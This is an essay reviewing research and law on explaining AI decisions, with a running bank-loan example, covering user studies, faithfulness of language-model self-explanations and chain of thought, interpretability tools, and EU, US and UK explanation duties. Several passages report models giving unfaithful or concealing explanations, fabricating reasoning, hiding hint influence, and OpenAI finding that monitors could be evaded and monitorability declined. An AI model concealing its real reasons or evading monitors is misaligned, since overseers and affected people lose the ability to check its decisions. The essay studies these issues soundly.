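*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments on how people respond to explanations. Many found that explanations increase trust, though some found no effect or the opposite. Most of those that measured acceptance found that explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice. Only a few measured whether people noticed wrong advice. A small portion measured how well people did the task, and their results conflicted. Direct evidence that explanations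 improve decisions is scarce, since only about one in nine of the machine-learning papers surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues included a user study.

Reinhard and colleagues also found that most of the experiments took place online. Many used mock-ups instead of working AI. Mock-ups let researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong, but researchers can learn little from them about what happens once people have used a system for months.

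Some individual results are more encouraging. Lee and Chew found that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople. The review describes the experiments without combining their numbers, so it can't show how large such benefits usually are.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld propose that these results are mixed because an explanation helps only as far as it lets someone verify the AI's answer. If the underwriter learns that the model refused an application because of debts of £200,000, but the applicant's documents show £20,000, he can find the error in seconds. If he learns instead that income contributed +0.05 to the score, he has nothing to check it against. Fok and Weld think most tasks are more like the second case, whatever the method of explanation.

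In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea that people check an AI's answer only when checking is worth the effort. Participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. In hard mazes, explanations that made the answer easier to check reduced overreliance, though the benefit depended on how hard the explanation itself was to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. Mazes are a favourable case because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall, whereas nobody can check a prediction that a borrower will default in the same way.

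Guo and colleagues reject the claim that only checkable explanations help. The underwriter can't use a warning that the model is often wrong about self-employed people to verify a particular score, but he can use it to decide when to rely more on his own knowledge. The apartment experiments support their view, since the note about an unusual layout helped even though it didn't indicate the right price. Fok and Weld's theory may hold for explanations of why the AI gave an answer, but not for information about when the AI tends to fail.

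### More trust in an unfavourable ruling

Explanations can increase people's trust in a decision made about them without helping them judge it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource, 2026) gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 among people who got no explanation and 4.22 among those who got one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an account of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an account of how it had reached its recommendation.

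The researchers attribute the extra trust to people feeling fairly treated and, above all, respected. That has some value in itself, and it can spare people the cost of hopeless appeals. But if the ruling is wrong, an appeal may be the only way to correct it, so an explanation that discourages the appeal does harm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and half of all losing parties appeal. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 40% for correct and wrong rulings alike, there will be 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings and 10 fewer against wrong ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on what is at stake. A useful explanation would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones.

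The experiment can't show whether either explanation did this, because it didn't compare right and wrong rulings. There is reason to doubt it, though, because a general explanation of how the AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation. The general explanation contains nothing about the individual case, so it can't help anyone tell a wrong ruling from a right one. People may also behave differently when they have really lost a case. A bank that wanted fewer complaints would still find these results attractive, whether or not its refusals were sound.

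### A trial in a real workplace

To find out whether explanations improve decisions at work, researchers need a job in which the right answer eventually becomes known, such as reading scans of patients who later have a biopsy. They could randomly assign each scan to one of three displays:

- the AI's recommendation and its confidence
- the same, with an explanation
- the same, with a warning when the patient belongs to a group on which the AI often fails

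The third display would also show how far published performance limits can replace explanations, as Afroogh and colleagues propose. The main result should be the quality of the final decisions, with missed disease and needless biopsies weighted by the harm they do. The researchers should also report the time taken, how often doctors accept right advice, and how often they overrule wrong advice, with the last two counted separately.

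Such a trial would have to be large, because good AI is seldom wrong. Suppose doctors overrule 30% of wrong recommendations and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. By the standard formula, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 350

wrong recommendations. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 7,000 scans per group, and more in practice because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other.

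In a simulation, researchers can deliberately give doctors dangerous advice, which they can't do with real patients. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed the records of six simulated sepsis patients and prescribed fluids and drugs with AI recommendations, some safe and some unsafe. A simulation could also include a placebo explanation, which is essential given the result for random highlights. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers made one by shuffling the numbers in an explanation so that they no longer matched the right inputs, without telling the doctors.

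If genuine explanations helped doctors overrule more unsafe advice than shuffled ones did, without making them reject more safe advice, the benefit would come from the explanations' content. The workplace trial would then show whether that benefit lasts when errors are rare and doctors are busy. If shuffled explanations helped just as much, doctors would be responding to the presence of an explanation, and a hospital would have no reason to pay for faithful explanations to help its doctors.

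## Whether explanations of language models do better

LIME and SHAP return numbers, but a language model can write an explanation in ordinary sentences. If the bank used one to assess applications, the woman it refused could ask the model why. She might also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Researchers could also try to identify the computations inside the model, the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Much of the field has already moved in this direction. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 19% were about mechanistic interpretability and 18% about feature attribution. They class chain of thought and studies of a model's internals as post-hoc methods too, so the same questions about faithfulness still apply.

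### Asking the model for its reasons

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that a model's answer to "why?" isn't an explanation of the model at all:

1. A language model produces an answer by predicting one piece of text after another.
2. When someone asks why it gave that answer, the model runs again and predicts text that suits the new request.
3. A real account of the mechanism would have to draw on facts about the first run, such as the model's weights or internal values.
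4. The second run has no access to those facts, so its text can't reflect them.

Sarkar concludes that these explanations are "outputs like any other" and calls them exoplanations because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. New York lawyers once filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

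In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the rough size of the total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it had to end in 5. If the estimate is off by less than five, only 95 fits both. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic also found the model making up plausible reasoning to support a given answer, which was visible in its internals but not in its text.

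These cases show that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but they don't show that it always is. Sarkar's fourth step is also too strong, because a model that explains itself in the same conversation can draw on internal values it computed while reading the question, and these may carry some information about how it reached its answer. Some explanations don't need such access. For example, the bank can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input.

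Whether self-explanations contain real information is therefore a question for experiments. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people, mostly from public datasets, and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in one or two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

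(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which is good evidence that their explanations contain some true information about their behaviour.

But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve into four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved, killing the men again. Such concealment doesn't seem to be general. When the task was to predict income, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common.

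Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. They infer that models have some private knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The two teams used different models and tasks, so the question is still open.

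*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of a model's explanations depends heavily on the model and the dataset, so a good record on medical questions wouldn't show that a lending model's explanations are faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can explain the same case differently each time it runs, so a bank could keep asking until it got an explanation it liked for a loan applicant.

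### What the reasoning text leaves out

Chain of thought looks more promising, because the model writes it first and can use it to reach the answer. Researchers test it by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. If the model now answers B, check whether its reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

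The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the model's text acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Young then tested 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Their rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

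Small differences between these rates mean little, because the measured rate depends on how cases are classified. In earlier work, Young had three automatic methods classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is far too little to explain the difference between 40% and 90%, so some models seem to disclose much more than others.

Users often see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned it in neither, so the answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases. If a note on the applicant's file had influenced the bank's model, a letter based on the model's answer would probably not mention the note.

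The hint test may also become less informative. Mayne and colleagues argue that planted hints will stop changing the answers of more capable models, which would leave researchers few changed answers to examine. A model could then look faithful on this test even if its explanations leave out other influences on its answers.

### Useful without being faithful

A model's reasoning text can help people supervise the model even if the text is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, typically another language model, to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a task. In almost every setting OpenAI tried, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning usually made monitoring easier, as did asking the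 model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", especially when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply.

A monitor, like someone debugging with LIME, only has to find enough clues to raise an alarm for people to investigate. The applicant's requirement is much stricter, because the text has to give the actual grounds for one decision.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell which steps of the reasoning mattered. They cut the text off after each step, let the model finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change it makes to that share:

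P(original answer, given the text through this step) − P(original answer, given the text before it)

In one geometry problem, two steps looked like routine checks, but the first changed nothing, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models given only the text were better than a simple baseline at picking out the important steps, but fell well short of what was achievable. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the original answer was wrong and much less when it was right.

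For many problems, the model was already likely to give the right answer before it had written much. With its longer reasoning mode switched on, the smallest model in the study was likely to answer correctly from the first step in 61% of responses, up from 24%. In such cases, the later text may contribute little. Important steps were more common on harder problems, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the influence of reasoning text to the difficulty of the task. Du and colleagues studied fairly small models solving mathematics problems, but their results suggest that when a model can easily reach a decision to refuse a loan, the decision may not depend on the reasons it writes down.

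*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the same reasoning can accompany opposite conclusions. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its reasoning texts were 96% as similar to each other as when its answers agreed, although GPT-4o was an exception. Reasoning that fits both a refusal and an approval doesn't explain why the model gave either one.

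Monitorability may not last. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests in which the models were told to try. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

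### Looking inside the model

Researchers who study a model's internals don't have to rely on what it writes. As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a list of thousands of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of patterns from a large dictionary:

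x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the list, each d is a pattern called a feature, and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for almost all features. Researchers or another language model then label each feature from the texts that activate it. For the loan application, the tool might return the labels "large debts", "self-employment" and "refusal".

These labels don't show whether the debts led to the refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that circuits can show this, because they describe how components of the model affect one another across layers. Circuit tracing produces a diagram, which might have an arrow from "large debts" to "refusal". Anthropic used this method to find the two routes in the addition example. The diagrams describe a more readable substitute for the model, so they can be wrong in the same way as LIME's formula. But researchers can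 test an arrow by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes.

More than one circuit can pass such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on simple tasks. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though its title suggests that different circuits can carry out the same computation, which would be reassuring.

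*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) extended the evidence to three families of language models answering ordinary questions. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds for lending, the explanation would be least settled for borderline applicants.

Analysts can also get different circuits by making different reasonable choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven such choices when analysing GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The settings all came from published software. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale turned each circuit into a statement of its size and main location in the model, of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two analyses gave different statements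 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

When Mahale held fixed the most influential choice, the measure of a circuit's quality, 59.4% of pairs still conflicted. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Part of the conflict came from differences in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the share of pairs in conflict fell to 27%. Random circuits conflicted more often than that, so the method does find something real. The study covered only one small model and one task, so it can't show how today's models would fare, but the bank's customers face the same problem with SHAP.

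### Whether the tools help with practical tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal values. The team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Tools that read internal values had more success later on a different task, helping investigators uncover goals or secret words that several groups had trained models to hide.

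That success may not carry over to ordinary behaviour, because a planted secret tends to stand out as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in mostly real conversations and found its causes by editing the prompt and running the model again. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30, so the original names had caused the error.

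They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with sparse autoencoders, or with two newer tools that describe internal values in words, than from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One of the newer tools' descriptions included the link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

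Karvonen and colleagues didn't test circuit tracing, which is designed to find such links, and they let Opus read internal values but not change them. Even so, the method that did explain these behaviours was a version of the counterfactual. It cost about $1 to $2 per investigation and needed no access to the model's internals.

### A true reason that doesn't help

Organisations can also use a language model only to write the explanation, while ordinary software makes the decision from written rules. The decision then involves no black box, but the explanation can still mislead the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The language model correctly explains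 that the assets are over the limit but doesn't mention the home. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again and is refused because of the home.

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, while everything else, including what the person is asking for, stays the same. In symbols, with x for the real case and D for the decision rule, there must be a case y such that

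D(y) = allow, and y differs from x only in cited facts that the person may change

When several reasons apply, an explanation must cite at least one fact from each. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who earns less than £35,000 or whose debts exceed half their income. The applicant, with £30,000 of income and £20,000 of debt, breaks both rules. Citing only her income is enough, because an income of £40,000 would satisfy both rules, but citing only her debts is not, because paying them off would leave her income too low. The housing family's two reasons have no fact in common, so their explanation must cite a fact from each.

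Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for American benefits. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the possible refusals with several reasons were like the family's, in that no single reason was enough. The models gave valid recourse at these rates when several reasons applied:

| Models | Explanations with valid recourse |
|---|---|
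| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |

Letting four open models reason first raised their scores from 40–77% to 89–99%. Refusals with four or more independent reasons were still hard, and the leading models averaged 84% on those. The strongest open model fell from 97% to 58% when it couldn't see the rules, which is a bad sign for language models that describe decisions made by a system they can't inspect.

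Checking whether an explanation's stated reasons are true doesn't reliably catch invalid recourse. When Arunkumar asked three language models to rate the explanations for correctness, the models gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of them, and the ratings separated valid recourse from invalid only slightly better than guessing. Two of the three models did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The best, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

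Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation can meet it without naming a change that would reverse the decision. Arunkumar also applied the exact changes that 13 of the models proposed in explanations addressed to the applicant. These reversed the decision in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The cases combined facts artificially under simplified rules, so real applicants might do better or worse. Sometimes no advice could have worked, because the refusal rested on something the applicant couldn't change, such as citizenship.

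The most effective remedy was to have software work out every reason and use the language model only to put the reasons into words. Three of the smaller models then gave valid recourse 95% of the time on average.

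## What the law requires an explanation to say

Several laws require organisations to explain automated decisions, but they differ on who must explain, what triggers the duty and what the explanation must contain. A bank, for example, may not have to disclose every reason for a refusal, even if it can work them all out.

| Law | Who must explain | When | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
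| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data processing | On request, for significant decisions made solely by automated means | The logic involved, and the significance and likely consequences of the processing |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | On request, for significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
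| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | On request, if assessing the borrower involved automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | With the refusal, or on request | The specific principal reasons |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22C | Whoever controls the data processing | For significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved |

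### The GDPR's disputed right

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their view, ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

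Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation. The phrase "right to an explanation" comes from debates about recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction, which lists an explanation among the safeguards people should have. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes how scholars have argued about this ever since. A narrow reading would let the bank describe its model in general terms. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites Dutch and Austrian rulings that required companies to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, not how those factors affected one person.

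Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have since made the right much stronger. In SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender did.

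The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would have had no duty to explain it. An organisation therefore can't avoid the GDPR simply by having one company calculate the score and another send the refusal.

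The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), was about what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Vienna court that referred the case noted that the information the agency later gave her suggested instead that her creditworthiness was very good.

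The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and clear enough for her to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court tied this to Article 22, because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

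The Court also suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But it didn't require national courts to accept one, and it didn't specify which counterfactual a company should choose when there are many. A company that picks the least embarrassing one may comply while leaving out what the applicant most needs to know.

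The Court held that a company doesn't have to disclose its trade secrets to everyone who asks, but can't refuse an explanation just by claiming secrecy. It also ruled out national laws that exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This gives an official a chance to compare the company's explanation with the model, but only if someone brings a complaint.

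### Decisions that involve a person

The GDPR's duty is easiest to avoid when a person makes the final decision. Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants, and a recruiter reads the ranking and the applications, then rejects most of the applicants. If the recruiter exercises real judgment, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act may still apply, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, whether or not a person was involved.

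Article 86 also applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. It does not apply to systems under the annex's entry on critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

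It isn't entirely clear when people can start using this right. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act as a whole became applicable on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the August date seems to apply to it.

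But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that no recruitment system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can rely on Article 86 until December 2027. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems listed in Annex III, and that list already exists. The applicant's reading fits the wording of the postponement better, but a court may have to decide. Article 111 also exempts many systems in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly.

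For consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive is more useful. EU countries have had to apply its rules since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it applies even if an underwriter considers the score alongside other evidence. A borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, state her view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides the right. That seems correct for consumers, but the directive doesn't protect a self-employed builder who borrows for his business, so he may still need Article 86.

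Unusually, the directive requires lenders to explain the risks of the automated processing. None of the five methods from the start of the debate can be used to do this. An applicant can't learn from a SHAP value for income how often the model wrongly refuses people, or whether it performs worse for self-employed people. The lender would have to test the model and publish the results alongside the explanation.

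### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It normally has to notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can cite "excessive obligations in relation to income" if that was really why it refused her, but it can't just say that she didn't reach its minimum score.

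Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An American notice may therefore be more specific than a European explanation of a system's logic but contain much less about what the applicant could change.

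The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 0.4, adds 0.01 for each $1,000 of income and subtracts 0.02 for each $1,000 of debt. An applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000 scores 0.3 but needs 0.6 to pass.

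| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $44,000 | $17,000 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Applicants who just passed | $36,000 | $8,000 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Her main problem is income under the first method and debt under the second. With only two factors, the lender could list both, but with twenty, the choice of method could determine which four she sees. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, the first method gives the same numbers as SHAP with all applicants as the comparison group. The second seems better for an applicant who wants to know why she missed the cut-off. In a model with strong interactions, no factor has a score of its own, so the lender has to use another method and show that its results are similar.

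The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse missing or vague reasons by pointing to a model's complexity. It added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that the explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders not to choose the nearest item on its sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason.

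The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders and applicants should check a circular's current status before relying on it. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models, and it doesn't depend on the circulars.

### British law after 2025

The refused applicant in the running example borrows in pounds, so British law applies to her. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on more grounds than before, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about such decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

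The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the rules should still apply if a bank clerk approves every refusal without looking at it. But Article 22C requires only "information about" the decision, and doesn't specify that this must include the bank's reasons. A refused applicant who wants more can use the right of access in Article 15, which still covers meaningful information about the logic involved.

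How much she will get is uncertain. The British provision has almost the same wording as the one in Dun & Bradstreet, but the UK left the EU before that judgment, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. They have good reason to follow it, because people can't make much use of a right to contest a decision if they don't know what to contest.

### How existing methods measure up

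Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which methods best fit the AI Act. They translated each duty into properties that an explanation should have. For Article 86, they decided that it should be faithful, robust and short. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on these properties and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Their ratings and formula give these results for four methods, with DiCE standing for counterfactuals:

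| Method | Faithful | Robust | Short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends on its full marks for faithfulness, meaning that it includes every input that matters and no others. Those marks are hard to accept given the earlier example of the applicant whose guarantor had a SHAP value of zero, even though losing the guarantor would have changed her score. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its average would fall to 0.67, level with counterfactuals. Sovrano and colleagues found that the rankings held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not test changes to the ratings. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature.

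The scores can help narrow down the methods worth testing, but they aren't presented as proof of compliance and shouldn't be read that way. Article 86 requires an account of the AI system's role in the procedure. A chart of SHAP values doesn't show whether an underwriter could overrule the model or ever did, so even a perfect chart would provide only part of that account.

State and colleagues showed explanations to specialists in the GDPR. They invented a bank that decided on loans using a model made of many decision trees, trained on German credit data. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts judged SHAP charts for the whole model and for single applicants, counterfactuals, and a method called LORE, which gives one rule to explain the refusal and another to explain how the applicant could have been approved.

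The experts found no method that clearly complied with the GDPR. They considered the SHAP chart of the whole model the least helpful, since it contained nothing about the applicant. They disagreed about whether SHAP charts for one applicant would let her contest the decision. A small majority thought counterfactuals would, partly because she could check whether the bank had her data right. But the experts generally thought neither would let her verify that the decision was lawful and fair. Several wanted plain text instead of charts, and one pointed out that even a lawyer who had read papers on the subject struggled with the charts.

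In one version of the case, the model wrongly predicted that the applicant was a high risk, and in another its prediction was right. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two versions. They may have thought people deserve the same explanation in either case, as some of them said. Either way, the study provides no evidence that these explanations helped them recognise a wrong refusal.

Nine experts are too few to rank the methods, especially as only four judged LORE and six judged counterfactuals. They also answered as if they were the bank's legal advisers, not its customers. Still, specialists in this law should find the explanations easier to use than most borrowers would, so their difficulties suggest that borrowers would struggle too.

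Neither the law nor the two studies cited here give lenders a clear standard for explanations. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), who interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts, note that the AI Act offers little technical guidance on explanations. In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) find that credit law also doesn't define what counts as a sufficient explanation or how to verify one. They also point to a conflict within data protection law. To compute SHAP values, a bank may need personal data about its other customers, but it isn't clear that the bank can lawfully reuse data it collected for another purpose.

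### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks even better technical methods would explain the wrong thing. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe the nerve signals or mood behind her ruling. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't just write that the expert decided. Górski argues that a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons.

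He argues that a list of weights satisfies the law on paper but gives the consumer nothing to argue against, and he calls this a "regulatory fiction". To justify the refusal, the bank might tell the applicant that it may lend only to people who are likely to repay, that she owes £20,000 on an income of £30,000, and why it thinks those debts make repayment unlikely. She could then dispute the figures, the rule or the reasoning, none of which she gets from SHAP's −0.25 for debt.

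A bank's justification for refusing an applicant can be reasonable without being the actual reason she was refused. Suppose the bank's model marked her down mainly for her postcode. A member of staff or a language model could look at her file afterwards and write a persuasive letter about her debts. Judges can also give reasons that weren't why they ruled as they did, but an appeal court can examine whether those reasons support the ruling. If the bank's letter never mentions the postcode, nobody is likely to ask whether using it was lawful.

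Górski reads the right as covering both technical explanations and justifications. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment partly supports him because it rejects bare formulas, but it also requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A letter that cites the applicant's debts would fail that test if the postcode had decided the case. A bank should therefore first establish what the model used, and then defend using it. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of expert rules to keep them accurate. Without those rules, fluent but inaccurate letters could make the problem worse.

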